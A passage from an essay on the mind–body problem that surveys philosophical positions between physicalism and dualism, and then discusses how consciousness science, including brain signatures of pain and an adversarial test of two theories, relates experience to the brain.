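The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also begins from rational agency. Kedziora, in *Habermas's Reconciliation of The Two Images*, explains that Habermas combines epistemic dualism with ontological monism. On this view, the perspective of a participant who gives and asks for reasons and that of an observer who looks for causes can't be reduced to each other, but there is only one reality, and people are part of nature. Habermas argues that science is something participants do. Scientists who weigh evidence have to assume that they are free to follow it, so a scientist who argued that nobody is free would contradict an assumption of their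 own work.

Kedziora sees a tension between Habermas's dualism and his monism. Habermas's argument seems to show that nobody can do science while regarding themselves only as an object. It doesn't show that the freedom scientists must assume is real, or explain what that freedom would be in a world where every event has a natural cause. The argument also isn't about feelings. A similar argument about pain would have to show that scientists must presuppose pain to do science, which is much less plausible.

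### The concept nobody has

Thomas Nagel thinks that feelings and brain states are necessarily connected and that people might one day see why. In "Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind–Body Problem" (1998), he accepts that our present concepts make the connection look contingent. He proposes that both concepts pick out features of a single state, and that we lack a concept of the state itself. Someone who had this third concept could see that such a state must feel a certain way and have certain physical features, and so would find zombies inconceivable.

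A posteriori physicalists settle for evidence that the mental and the physical are connected, whereas Nagel wants to understand why they are, as we understand why water's molecules make it liquid. He also rejects the physicalists' assumption that the underlying state is simply physical.

Nobody can say what the new concept would be like, which is the obvious difficulty with Nagel's view. James Clerk Maxwell's concept of an electromagnetic field gives some reason for hope, because it explained why electricity and magnetism are related when nobody had understood this before. But the field is itself a matter of structure and dynamics, and it explains other facts about structure and dynamics, so it isn't an example of a concept that connects such facts with a feeling. Colin McGinn has suggested that human beings may be unable to form the concept, much as a dog can't form the concept of a prime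 number. If so, Nagel's view might be true even though nobody could ever confirm it.

### The inner nature of matter

Russellian monists look for the underlying thing in the inner nature of matter, which physics leaves out because it describes only what matter does. If that nature is experience, or something that gives rise to experience, then Nadia's pain would be part of what produces physical effects in her brain, without interfering with the physical causes.

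Balog distinguishes Russellian monism from a similar-sounding view that Chalmers once suggested, in which very simple physical systems might have "proto-conscious" states joined to their physical states by laws of nature. That view is still dualist, because the laws could have been different. In Russellian monism, proto-consciousness is the basis of physical powers, so a God who created matter would have created proto-consciousness in doing so.

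Philosophers disagree about whether to call these views physicalist. Daniel Stoljar and Galen Strawson do, because on these views consciousness is part of the nature of physical things. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, classes panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found throughout nature, as non-physicalist, along with dualism and idealism. If "physical" means whatever structure and dynamics can describe, Mørch's classification is better.

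The chief objection is the combination problem. If electrons have tiny experiences, we need an explanation of how billions of these add up to one person's headache. William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However hard each man thinks of his word, and however closely they stand together, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Balog considers it at least as hard to see how micro-experiences could combine into a human experience as how unfeeling particles could produce one. Russellian monists who say matter has only the ingredients of experience don't need to combine small subjects into a large one, but they do have to explain how something that isn't experience becomes experience, which is close to the original problem.

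It is also doubtful that Russellian monism explains how pain moves an arm. If matter with a different inner nature could have had exactly the same powers, Nadia's arm would have moved even without her pain, as it would for the property dualist. A Russellian monist can deny that any other nature could have had those powers, but nobody can see why only this one could.

### Physical properties that one must have to understand

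Howell (2009), in *The Ontology of Subjective Physicalism*, accepts that everything in the world is physical but denies that physics can tell us everything about it. He begins with Paul Churchland's joke against dualism. Suppose that Mary, in her black-and-white room, learns all about "ectoplasm", an immaterial substance that is supposed to produce experience. She still won't know what it is like to see red. Howell concludes that this is because her books are objective, not because of the kind of stuff they describe.

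Howell calls a theory objective if it never requires people to be in a state in order to understand that state fully. He holds that a completed physics could refer to every property, but that people can fully grasp some properties only by having them. On his view, when Mary sees red, she learns more about a property she had already read about.

The dualist will ask what this "more" is. If Mary discovers a new property, dualism seems to be true, and if she doesn't, it is unclear what she has learned. Howell answers that she comes to know a new *aspect* of an old property. He compares aspects to the front and back halves of an indivisible atom, as the ancient atomists conceived of it. The mind can tell the halves apart, but nothing could separate them. In the same way, nothing could remove the feel of a pain and leave the physical property behind. So Howell denies that Nadia's arm would have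 moved without the feel, since the neural property that moved it would not have existed either.

This answer relies on Howell's view that properties are what they are regardless of how anyone thinks about them. He therefore rejects the principle behind the property dualism argument. He points out that, on that principle, identifying two properties with each other would only increase the number of properties. He also thinks that possible worlds are what they are regardless of how anyone thinks about them, so being able to conceive of something is good but fallible evidence that it is possible.

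Howell's comparison with atoms is weakest where he most needs it, because anyone who understands that an atom takes up space can work out that it has two halves, but nobody can work out from a neural property that it has a feel. Howell can reply that this is just what it means for the feel to be subjective, but then it remains a brute fact that the aspects are inseparable. He admits that the subjective physicalist's closest ally may be the property dualist. Both think that certain states have a feel, that one must be in those states to grasp the feel, and that physics leaves it out. They disagree about whether the feel is a separate property, and one may wonder how much of that disagreement is about the world.

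### Could physicalism and dualism both be true?

Howell thinks that there is a right way to count properties. In *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem*, Balog proposes that there isn't, and that physicalism and one form of property dualism are both true. This form accepts causal closure and also says that experiences cause movements, so it has to say that these movements have two sufficient causes. Balog sets the other rivals aside. Epiphenomenalism and idealism are too implausible, there is no good reason to believe in souls, and evidence could have turned up for minds that fill gaps in physics but hasn't. One can set out the case for the proposal in six steps:

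1. As long as closure holds, no possible evidence favours physicalism over this form of dualism, or the reverse.
2. No a priori principle that both sides accept favours either view.
3. Neither view is clearly better overall.
4. The two sides have different concepts of a property and of necessity, and each view is true when stated in its own concepts.
5. The world has no built-in structure that makes one set of concepts the correct one.
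6. So both views are true.

Property dualists can agree with physicalists about every observation, and they also accept a complete physical explanation of every action. The two sides disagree only about whether the connection between brain and experience is necessary or a law of nature. Balog thinks the debate about zombies ends in a stalemate, so it doesn't settle this question. Physicalists have the simpler account of how pain moves an arm, while dualists have the simpler account of what possibility is. Balog sees no common scale for weighing these advantages to decide which view is better overall.

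So far this shows only that the question may be unanswerable. Many philosophers believe that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is either true or false even though mathematicians can't settle it from the standard axioms. Balog needs the fourth and fifth steps to show that there is no real disagreement.

The philosopher W. V. Quine counted two theories as one if they fit the same evidence and reinterpreting the terms of the first could make it logically equivalent to the second. For example, swapping the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics would produce a theory that contradicts the textbooks, but anyone who knew about the swap could translate it back. Balog grants that physicalism and dualism fail this test. No such substitution turns the dualist claim that a law of nature connects physical and conscious states into the physicalist claim that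 they are connected in every possible world.

According to Balog, dualists and physicalists differ in their more basic concepts. For the dualist, forming the right kind of concept of a property gives us insight into what the property is. Two distinct concepts that share both a primary and a secondary intension can't refer to the same property. For the physicalist, properties are whatever enters into causes and effects, and two such concepts can refer to the same one. The sentence "Nadia's pain is a neural firing" can then be false in the dualist's terms and true in the physicalist's. Similarly, the conceivability principle is part of what the dualist means by "possible", rather than something everyone has to accept whatever else they believe, like 2 + 2 = 4.

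Balog doesn't think this makes the dispute merely verbal in the ordinary way. If yesterday was 10°C and today is 20°C, today is twice as hot in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where the figures are 50 and 68. Nobody finds this mysterious, because both sides can describe the weather in shared terms. Balog holds that physicalists and dualists share no more basic description of mind and brain, and that this is why their dispute seems so deep. The proposal resembles Hilary Putnam's view that the world doesn't come ready-made and that people can describe it equally well in different schemes. Balog's proposal doesn't imply that anything in the world is vague or indeterminate.

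A realist will reply that the world has a structure of its own and that at most one of the two schemes can fit it. David Bohm and Hugh Everett, for example, gave very different accounts of the reality that quantum mechanics describes. Even if no experiment could tell their theories apart, most philosophers would say that at least one of them is wrong. Balog accepts that one can reasonably side with the realist, but says that nothing we know rules the proposal out and that the proposal explains why the mind–body problem is so hard.

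Balog's earlier paper defending physicalism illustrates the intuitive appeal of the realist's position. Balog described the dispute in terms of what God had to do to create the world. According to physicalism, God had only to create the basic physical things and their laws and set the universe going, while dualism requires God to have also created mental properties and laws connecting them with physical ones. Intuitively, God either had this extra work to do or didn't. A defender of the later proposal has to answer that what counts as extra work depends on the concepts used to describe it.

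That answer is less strange than it sounds, because the two sides agree about everything that actually happens, including who is in pain, when, and how they respond. The two sides disagree about how many properties are involved and what could have happened instead, and one might expect a choice of concepts to matter to those questions.

The proposal still has two weaknesses. The third step requires physicalism and dualism to be equally good overall, but Hill and McLaughlin, among others, think physicalism is better, and they are probably right if simplicity has any weight when the evidence is equal. The fifth step has little support besides the stalemate itself, which human ignorance would explain just as well. Accepting the proposal would also require physicalists to give up the claim that the world is fundamentally physical, and dualists to give up the claim that physicalism leaves something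 out however the world is described. The proposal is therefore better seen as a rival to both views than as a way of keeping them.

### Facts that hold only for someone

Balog's two sides also agree that there is a single world, which one could in principle describe without saying who one is. List (2023) denies this in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*. He claims first that some facts about experience are first-personal. On his view, when Nadia thinks "I am in pain", the fact she is thinking of is different from the fact that Nadia is in pain. Physical facts are third-personal, and List argues that even all the third-personal facts together leave the first-personal ones open. He borrows an example from David Lewis, in which two gods live on different mountains and know every impersonal truth about the world, but neither knows which god he is. List concludes that physical facts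 do not necessitate first-personal facts, and that physicalism is false.

The same reasoning counts against ordinary dualism. If we add phenomenal properties to the list of what exists, the list will include the fact that Nadia has one and her neurologist has another, but it still won't include the fact of which person I am.

The usual reply is that there are no first-personal facts, only first-personal ways of expressing facts. On this view, "I am in pain", said by Nadia, reports the same fact as "Nadia is in pain". List answers that this leaves out the world as each of us finds it, a phrase he takes from Chalmers. But the gods' ignorance doesn't require a special kind of fact. Few people would conclude that geography is incomplete because Perry's hiker can't find herself on the map, and the gods may be in the same position.

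DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, show that if there are first-personal facts and more than one person is conscious, objectivism is false. They define objectivism as the view that reality is one world, whose facts are consistent with each other and are not relative to anything. Suppose that Nadia is in pain and her neurologist isn't. If each has first-personal facts, reality includes both "I am in pain" and "I am not in pain", which contradict each other.

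That leaves three options, each hard to accept. The first is to say that first-personal facts hold only relative to a subject. But it is true for everybody that Nadia is in pain relative to Nadia's perspective, so such facts no longer seem first-personal. The second is to accept that reality as a whole is incoherent but has coherent fragments, as Kit Fine has suggested. The third is to give each subject a world of their own. *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (List 2022) develops this last idea, on which the shared third-personal world depends on the first-personal ones.

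DeBrota and List acknowledge that abandoning objectivism for the sake of consciousness alone might seem ad hoc. They argue that quantum mechanics gives similar reason to doubt it, though they don't claim that either subject explains the other. Such a parallel helps only those who already find first-personal facts hard to deny.

Whether this is a third option or a kind of dualism depends on what first-personal facts contain. If they cover only which person one is, they have little to do with feeling. Two unfeeling robots with the same complete database could each lack the information about which robot it was. Howell makes the converse point about Mary. In her room she can know that she will see a rose at three o'clock, and she can point to a brain scan and think "I will have an experience like that", without knowing what red looks like. List agrees that first-personal facts are richer than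 facts about who, where or when one is. But the richer part is how things feel to the subject, and property dualists also hold that physical facts don't necessitate how things feel. List's view differs from theirs about the structure of reality, but it is no closer to physicalism.

Lynne Rudder Baker's version is harder to classify. Baker (2013), in *Naturalism and the first-person perspective*, argues that no wholly impersonal account of reality can be adequate, and calls her position "near-naturalism". Flanagan (2015), in *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective*, a review of the book, explains that Baker counts both a simple experience of pain and a thought such as "I am glad I am a philosopher" as first-person facts, though only the thought requires a concept of oneself. Reichlin, in *Introduction*, an overview of papers on her work, reports that Baker denies being a dualist. She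 thinks persons necessarily have bodies and belong to linguistic communities, and that nobody has infallible access to a private inner realm.

This separates Baker from Descartes, but a property dualist can also believe that every person has a body and deny that people are infallible about their own minds. To avoid property dualism, Baker would need to show that the physical facts, perhaps together with facts about language and society, necessitate the first-person ones. That is at least conceivable for thoughts about oneself, since children learn to use the word "I" from other people. But nobody learns to feel pain that way, so Baker, like everyone else, still faces the question of whether the physical facts necessitate a simple pain.

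## How explanations connect experience with the brain and behaviour

A neurologist can study Nadia's pain without first deciding whether the physical facts necessitate it. But to explain the pain, they have to connect three things. The first is the phenomenal datum that Nadia is in pain and that the pain feels a certain way. The second is a neural description of what is happening in her brain. The third is a behavioural or functional description of what the pain does, such as making her wince, reach for an aspirin and say that her shoulder hurts.

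The argument that a theory of consciousness needs all three goes roughly like this:

1. Experiences occur and feel a certain way, and a theory of consciousness should explain this.
2. Only the person who has an experience is directly aware of it, so researchers learn about it from what that person says and does.
3. What people say and do has causes in the brain.
4. So a theory that explains experience, and that researchers can test, has to relate the experience both to the behaviour that is evidence for it and to the brain processes that produce the behaviour.

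Nobody could check whether a given brain process accompanies pain if the theory left out behaviour. Without the phenomenal datum, the theory might explain everything Nadia says about her pain but not the pain itself. Dualists and physicalists can both accept the second and third steps. The dispute is about the first step, particularly whether the data include experience itself or only what people say and believe about it.

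### First-person data and bridging principles

In *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2004) argues that the data for a science of consciousness include experience. He calls facts about behaviour and brain processes third-person data, and facts about subjective experience first-person data. When someone listens to music, for example, the third-person data include the sound, its effects on the ear and the auditory cortex, and whatever the listener says. He thinks a science of music that explained all of these but not what it is like to hear the music would be seriously incomplete.

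Scientists explain third-person data by finding a mechanism that performs some function, as Watson and Crick did when they showed how DNA could transmit inherited traits. Chalmers argues that this method can't fully explain first-person data. In his view, third-person data concern structure and dynamics, which explain only more structure and dynamics, and how an experience feels is neither.

The last premise is the explanatory gap again, and an a posteriori physicalist can answer it as before, by identifying the feeling with something in the brain. Chalmers mentions the view that good enough correlations between brain states and consciousness would count as a reductive explanation.

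Chalmers still expects a science of consciousness to succeed. Experience and brain processes vary together, so scientists can look for bridging principles, which link kinds of experience with kinds of physical process. The first ones will probably be narrow. The sleep researcher Allan Hobson, for instance, has proposed a principle that links levels of neurochemical activity with waking, sleeping and dreaming. Chalmers hopes scientists will eventually find principles that apply to every conscious system and are as simple as the basic laws of physics, but he says we have little idea what they would look like.

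One might object that more than one person should be able to observe data. Chalmers replies that researchers can treat a report of an experience much like another scientist's report of a measurement, and accept it unless they have reason to doubt it. They have to assume that other people are conscious and mostly describe their experiences correctly, but physicists also have to assume that there is an external world. This is a fair defence of relying on reports, but a physicist can usually check a colleague's measurement by repeating it, whereas nobody else can check Nadia's pain by having it.

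### What researchers assume before the experiment

Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, points out that researchers have no "consciousness meter", a device they could point at people to read off their experiences. They therefore need a principle for deciding when a subject is conscious of something. They have to adopt it before the experiment, because they can't measure consciousness independently to check whether the principle is right. The usual principle is that if people say they see something, they are conscious of it.

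Animals can't say what they see, so researchers use other behaviour as a report. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues showed monkeys a different image in each eye. In people, this makes the experience alternate between the two images, although neither image changes. The researchers trained the monkeys to signal each switch by pressing a bar, and recorded from neurons during the task. Firing in the primary visual cortex mostly followed the images, while firing in the inferior temporal cortex, a later visual area, followed the switches that the monkeys signalled. This suggests that the later area is more closely tied to visual experience, but only if the bar-pressing reflects what the monkeys experienced.

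Chalmers thinks the underlying principle in such work is that information is conscious when it is directly available for controlling many kinds of behaviour, including speech. He calls this global availability, and sets out the reasoning behind the search in three lines:

1. Consciousness goes with global availability. (Assumption)
2. Global availability goes with a certain neural process. (Experimental result)
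3. So consciousness goes with that neural process.

The experiment supports only the second line. Any neural process researchers find this way will probably be a mechanism that makes information available, because that is what they were looking for. This helps explain why, in 1998, Chalmers could list twenty rival proposals about the neural basis of consciousness. Several might be right, because the brain could make information available by several mechanisms, and scientists can describe one mechanism at different levels. But none of them would show why availability comes with experience, because researchers assume the connection in the first line.

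Gertler draws a stronger conclusion from the role of reports. Following Alvin Goldman, she calls a method objective if different researchers could use it on the same phenomenon and would get the same results. Introspection is not objective in this sense, because only one person can introspect a given experience. Yet somebody has to introspect before a scanner can detect a tickle, and dualists think the scientist must also have felt one to understand the result. They therefore accept what Gertler calls the subjectivity of consciousness, the claim that a purely objective science could not give a complete account of consciousness.

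Most physicalists expect that scientists could eventually do without introspection. The history of temperature makes this look plausible. People first judged how hot things were by touch, and they had to rely on those judgements to calibrate early thermometers. Now we trust the thermometer over the hand, because a metal railing that feels colder than a wooden one may be at the same temperature. Scientists might likewise start by calibrating a brain measure against people's reports of their experience, and later use the measure to correct those reports.

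But the comparison has the weakness that Kripke found in comparisons between pain and heat. We can trust a thermometer over the hand because being cold is different from feeling cold. If Nadia feels pain and the brain measure indicates none, the measure seems to be wrong. A physicalist could reply that a sufficiently well-confirmed identity would give us reason to doubt her, but that reply assumes the identity and so can't be used to establish it.

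### Dennett's alternative

Daniel Dennett thought scientists could account adequately for experience without counting it as a separate kind of data. In *Who's On First?*, Dennett (2003) defends a method he calls heterophenomenology, the study of someone else's experience as it seems to them.

The researcher begins by recording what the subject says and does, along with any measurements of the brain. The researcher then has the speech transcribed. Dennett imagined three stenographers doing this independently, as bij de Weg explains in *Explaining Consciousness and the Duality of Method*. Next, the researcher interprets the words as assertions, questions and corrections made by a rational person with beliefs and desires. Pressing a button can also count as an assertion if the subject has agreed what it will mean. From this, the researcher compiles a catalogue of what the subject believes about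 their own experience.

The catalogue is neutral about whether the beliefs are true. Dennett compares this with reading a novel, where we can say what happens in the story without asking whether it really happened. The subject has complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is going on inside them. Nadia's catalogue would include the belief that she has a sharp pain behind her left shoulder blade and, if she said so, the belief that something about the pain is impossible to describe. Researchers would explain the catalogue later, using everything scientists know about her brain and surroundings.

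Dennett says that psychologists already work this way. When Roger Shepard and his students asked people whether two line drawings showed the same object from different angles, most said that they rotated one of the drawings in their mind. Shepard tested these reports by measuring how long people took to answer, and found that the time increased steadily with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees. Even then, other psychologists proposed different explanations, and the debate continued for decades.

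Dennett's best example is masked priming. Researchers flash a word on a screen and immediately cover it with a blank or patterned rectangle. People say they saw only the rectangle, but if they then have to complete a word beginning with "fri", those shown "cold" are more likely to choose "frigid", and those shown "scared" are more likely to choose "fright". They may have seen the word and instantly forgotten it, or they may never have consciously seen it. They can't tell which, and this is a good reason not to expect introspection to answer every question about experience. Dennett argues that only a theory that had already succeeded elsewhere could settle the matter, for example by showing that people can make this kind of discrimination only when they are conscious of what they are discriminating.

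### Does heterophenomenology leave out the experience?

Levine objected that the data should include conscious experiences themselves, not only people's judgements about them. Dennett replied that adding the experiences would not help. If people have experiences they don't believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to anyone else. If they believe they have experiences that they don't have, then the belief is what needs explaining.

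The reply deals with cases in which belief and experience don't match, but usually they do. When Nadia is in pain and believes that she is, there seem to be two things to explain, and an explanation of her belief might not explain her pain. It might if the pain causes the belief or is part of it, as some accounts of phenomenal concepts hold. But the theory would then have to include the pain itself, and could not just explain a belief about pain while leaving open whether that belief is true.

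Chalmers prefers what the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology, which treats a report as evidence of an experience unless there is a particular reason to doubt it. Dennett challenged both of them to describe an experiment that their method would allow and his would not. Chalmers conceded that there isn't one, because any report that he treats as a guide to experience Dennett can treat as a guide to belief. He thinks the difference is in how one interprets the results. Chalmers also thinks that psychologists who study unconscious perception are arguing about experience when they argue about whether speech or some other response is the best sign that a person saw something.

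Once scientists have explained everything Nadia believes about her pain, Dennett's method leaves nothing more to explain, while Chalmers would still want an explanation of the pain itself. Dennett is right that his catalogue is a neutral starting point that both illusionists and dualists could use. But the claim that it contains *all* the data to be explained is not neutral, because a dualist or a phenomenal realist would reject it before any experiment began.

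Hutto (2005), in *Turning hard problems on their heads*, also objects that unless we take it for granted that people are expressing how things appear to them, we can't interpret their words as descriptions of experience and are left with noises. Dennett might answer that we understand novels without believing them, but we can do so only because we already know what words like "pain" mean, and we learned this from people we believed to be in pain.

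### Training, conversation and two kinds of question

The biologist Francisco Varela thought that first-person data were problematic partly because people lacked skill in describing their experience. Scientists have spent centuries improving their instruments, but most experimental subjects have never practised such description. Varela's neurophenomenology combines brain measurements with careful first-person investigation in the tradition of the philosopher Edmund Husserl.

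Antoine Lutz, Varela and two colleagues tried this in 2002. People respond differently to the same stimulus on different occasions, and researchers usually average out this variation as noise. Lutz and his colleagues showed people a three-dimensional illusion while recording the electrical activity of their brains, and asked them to describe their state of mind on each trial, including how prepared they had felt. The researchers grouped the trials by these descriptions and found that, before the image appeared, patterns of synchrony at the front of the head varied with how ready people said they had been.

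The result suggests that skilled reports can help scientists find order in data that would otherwise look random. But Chalmers warns that training people to observe their experience may teach them to find what the trainer expects. Introspectionist psychology collapsed when rival schools couldn't agree on what they observed.

Varela and Jonathan Shear also wanted experimenters to empathise with their subjects, drawing on first-hand knowledge of the same kind of experience. Dennett asks whether this would stop men from studying the experience of women, or people with no musical training from studying musicians. He says we can find out whether shared experience improves research by comparing the results. He also accepts training subjects. Neurophenomenology therefore seems to be a way of getting better reports rather than a rival account of what reports are evidence for.

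Hutto thinks that Chalmers and Dennett both start from the wrong standpoint. He discusses an illusion in which a yellow blob covered in black dots appears to move, although only the dots are moving. When people learn this, they say that the blob *looked* as if it was moving. Hutto argues that they are withdrawing a claim about the screen and explaining why they made it, not reporting on an inner blob that might or might not have moved. They can withdraw and explain the claim only because they have learned to talk with others about things that everyone can see. He concludes that the data are neither purely first-personal nor purely third-personal, and that investigation has to begin in conversation, from a "second-personal" standpoint.

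This is a plausible account of how people learn to talk about the way things look. It fits pain less well, because when Nadia says that her shoulder hurts, she is not withdrawing a claim about anything visible. Hutto doesn't deny that experience has a first-personal side, only that we can describe it without a shared language. One can accept this and still ask how Nadia's pain is related to her brain. He would say that the question arises from treating experiences as objects or properties, when they are ways whole people encounter the world. But people can encounter the world painfully or painlessly, and neurologists still want to know what makes the difference.

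Bij de Weg distinguishes the two perspectives by the questions people ask from them. A doctor who asks what is causing a pain wants an answer about nerves or inflammation, which should be the same whoever gives it. If the doctor asks what the pain feels like, the answer concerns this patient's experience, and an interpretation of it is correct only if the patient could confirm it. He similarly distinguishes the causes of an action from the agent's reasons for it. He criticises Dennett's heterophenomenology for collecting answers to first-person questions only to use them in answering third-person ones.

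He is right that these are different questions, and that a doctor could not learn how to understand the patient from a complete account of the nerves. He also claims that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. That may be true of the methods, but it doesn't follow that they study two different things. Doctors also routinely use the answer to one question to help with the other. For example, they infer from a piercing pain in the foot where to look for an injury.

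### A brain measure trained on reports of pain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, used reports of pain to build something closer to a pain meter. In four studies totalling 114 healthy people, they applied heat to each person's left forearm during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

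In the first study, the researchers used machine learning to find a pattern of brain activity that predicted how much pain people reported. They call this pattern a signature. It is a set of weights, one for each small region of the brain included in the analysis. Multiplying the activity in each region by its weight and adding up the results gives the predicted pain. To test the method, they predicted each person's ratings using a signature trained only on the other participants. They then applied the finished signature to new people.

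| Study | Procedure | Main result | Where reports entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20 people) | Heat at four levels, from warm to painful | The average error was 0.96 points on a 9-point scale | Ratings set the temperatures, trained the signature and measured its accuracy |
| 2 (33 people) | Six temperatures from 44.3 to 49.3°C, in a different scanner | The signature separated painful from non-painful heat with 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity | People said whether each stimulus hurt, and how much |
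| 3 (40 people) | Heat, and photographs of a friend and of an ex-partner, after a recent break-up | Given one scan of each, the signature picked out heat pain over rejection 95% of the time | People said they still felt rejected, and rated the heat |
| 4 (21 people) | Heat before and during an infusion of remifentanil, a strong painkiller | The response fell by 53% at the highest concentration of the drug | The signature came from the ratings in study 1 |

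Sensitivity here is the proportion of painful conditions that the signature classed as painful, and specificity is the proportion of non-painful ones it classed as not painful. In the third study, the signature did no better than chance at distinguishing the ex-partner from the friend. In the fourth, the response fell by about as much when people believed they were not receiving the drug as when they knew they were.

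In the second study, the signature predicted how painful people found a stimulus even after Wager and colleagues controlled for its temperature. But it also distinguished strong from mild warmth when neither hurt, so it partly reflects how intense a sensation is.

Strictly, the signature predicts a rating. To conclude that someone is in pain, researchers must also assume that people's ratings reflect how they feel. Chalmers says researchers make this kind of assumption before the experiment. Wager and colleagues accept that the signature could not rule out pain with an unusual neural basis. So if Nadia said that she was in agony and her signature response was low, they would have to consider that her pain might differ from the pain the signature was trained on. They also point out that nobody had validated the signature for patients' own pain, as opposed to pain from heat in a laboratory.

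Later work has improved the predictions and shown where they fail. *Quantifying cerebral contributions to pain beyond nociception* combined the signature with a second one, trained on differences in pain that stimulus strength doesn't explain. Together they accounted for 25.7% of the variation in ratings of single stimuli. When the researchers averaged over 25 trials with similar ratings, which removes much of the noise, the figure rose to 89.4%.

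Comparisons between people are harder. Hoeppli, Nahman-Averbuch and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between individual differences in self-reported pain intensity*, found that differences in how much pain people report did not match differences in their brain activation. The scans may miss something, or people may rate the same pain differently, with one person calling it 7 out of 10 and another calling it 5.

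Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable way to tell whether two people share it. Nadia can say that today's pain is worse than yesterday's, and others can understand that relation between her experiences, but she can't compare her pain directly with someone else's. Kleiner argues that a scientific theory can't refer directly to the non-collatable aspects, though it can use the relations. This fits the work of Wager and colleagues, who got their best results by comparing two scans of the same person. Such comparisons don't require everybody to use the rating scale in the same way.

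Chronic pain may vary even more from person to person. Suh's *AI Decodes the "Brain Fingerprint" of Chronic Pain* describes a 2026 study in which researchers scanned two patients repeatedly over more than half a year to decode pain that comes and goes without any stimulus. In *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*, Woo, one of the researchers, says that a model that worked for one patient failed for the other.

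In *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues hold that self-report will always be the gold standard for measuring pain. Woo agrees that no brain measure can prove or disprove that someone is in pain, but adds that words, too, are expressions of pain and not the pain itself. He thinks brain measures could still help where reports are unreliable, for example in drug trials, where people's expectations influence what they say.

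When subjects can't report their experiences, as with infants, researchers have to rely on their similarity to people who can. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* notes that painful stimuli produce broadly similar brain activity in infants and adults, but that infants also show activity in regions such as the hippocampus and show none in some regions that are active in adults. How much these differences matter depends on which features of the adult pattern go with the feeling of pain.

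### Two theories put to the same test

The pain signature's developers offered it as a measuring tool, not as a theory of why anything hurts. Two prominent theories are meant to explain consciousness itself. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, which is roughly the extent to which a system's parts work as a whole.

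In 2025 a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published a test of both theories, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of each theory helped design the test and committed to predictions in advance. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with fMRI, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull.

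Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity involving the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared, and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active, and in synchrony with each other, for as long as the image was there. Each side was partly right. Some areas at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the image lasted, but the researchers did not find lasting synchrony between them. Part of the frontal cortex contained information about what people saw, but only limited information about some features of the images, and the researchers generally found no second burst when the image vanished.

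This test relies less on reports than the pain studies do. Participants pressed a button when they saw certain target images, but they did not describe their experience of each one. The test therefore depends on the assumption that an alert person looking at a clear picture consciously sees it for as long as it is on the screen. This assumption is reasonable, but if people's awareness of an image often faded before the image disappeared, the missing second burst would be weaker evidence against the workspace theory.

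### Identity, law or aspect

If research of this kind yielded an exact bridging principle for pain, physicalists could still take it as evidence that pain is identical to a neural process, and property dualists could take it to be a law of nature. Chalmers points out that it would also fit an aspect view, on which the pain and the neural process are two sides of one thing.

Experiments that change the brain don't decide between these views either. When remifentanil reduces the neural response and people feel less pain, the physicalist says that the drug has reduced the neural process that the pain consists in. The dualist says that it has removed some of the pain's physical cause, and the aspect theorist says that both sides of one process have weakened together. All three would predict the same ratings and scans. The two theories in the 2025 test are also compatible with more than one of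 these views. Tononi states his as an identity, but a dualist could accept his account of integrated information and say that a law connects it with experience.

Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, thinks this shows that the question is not scientific. He argues that science describes the world from no particular point of view, whereas experience exists only from someone's point of view, so no scientific theory could explain it. He asks how anyone could state or confirm laws that connect physical states with experiences. Scientists can study which brain processes accompany reported experiences, but he thinks these findings can't explain experience.

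The question about confirmation is a good one, and it applies to physicalists as well as dualists. A physicalist who wants to confirm that pain is a certain neural process has to rely on the same reports to know when people are in pain. Where experiments can't decide between the views, simplicity might still favour one, as it did for the chemists who identified salt with NaCl.

Experiments could still cast doubt on causal closure if physiologists found a neuron firing without enough physical causes to make it fire. But they would find this by measuring neurons, not by matching brain activity more closely to reports.

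## Whether dualism is treated as taboo, and whether it should be

If no experiment can currently decide between physicalism and dualism, something else must explain why most philosophers prefer physicalism. They may have weighed the arguments, but some critics suspect that dualism is taboo. This could mean that few people accept it, that people dismiss it without argument, or that defending it harms a career. Unpopularity alone doesn't make a view taboo. Hardly anyone believes that the sun goes round the earth, for example, but astronomers can explain why that view is false.

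### How many philosophers are dualists?

The best figures come from two surveys by David Bourget and Chalmers. *What do philosophers believe?* (2014) describes the first, from 2009. They invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 931 took part. One of the 30 questions was "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents could accept or lean towards either answer, or give another, such as that the question was too unclear. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* repeated the question with a broader group of 7,685 philosophers around the world, of whom 1,785 took part. Both surveys also included a question about zombies. The last column of the table covers only departments comparable to those in the first survey.

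| Answer | 2009 | 2020, everyone | 2020, comparable departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism about the mind | 56.5% | 51.9% | 57.4% |
| Non-physicalism about the mind | 27.1% | 32.1% | 25.8% |
| Zombies are inconceivable | 16.0% | 16.4% | 13.1% |
| Zombies are conceivable but not possible | 35.6% | 36.5% | 36.9% |
| Zombies are possible | 23.3% | 24.4% | 19.9% |

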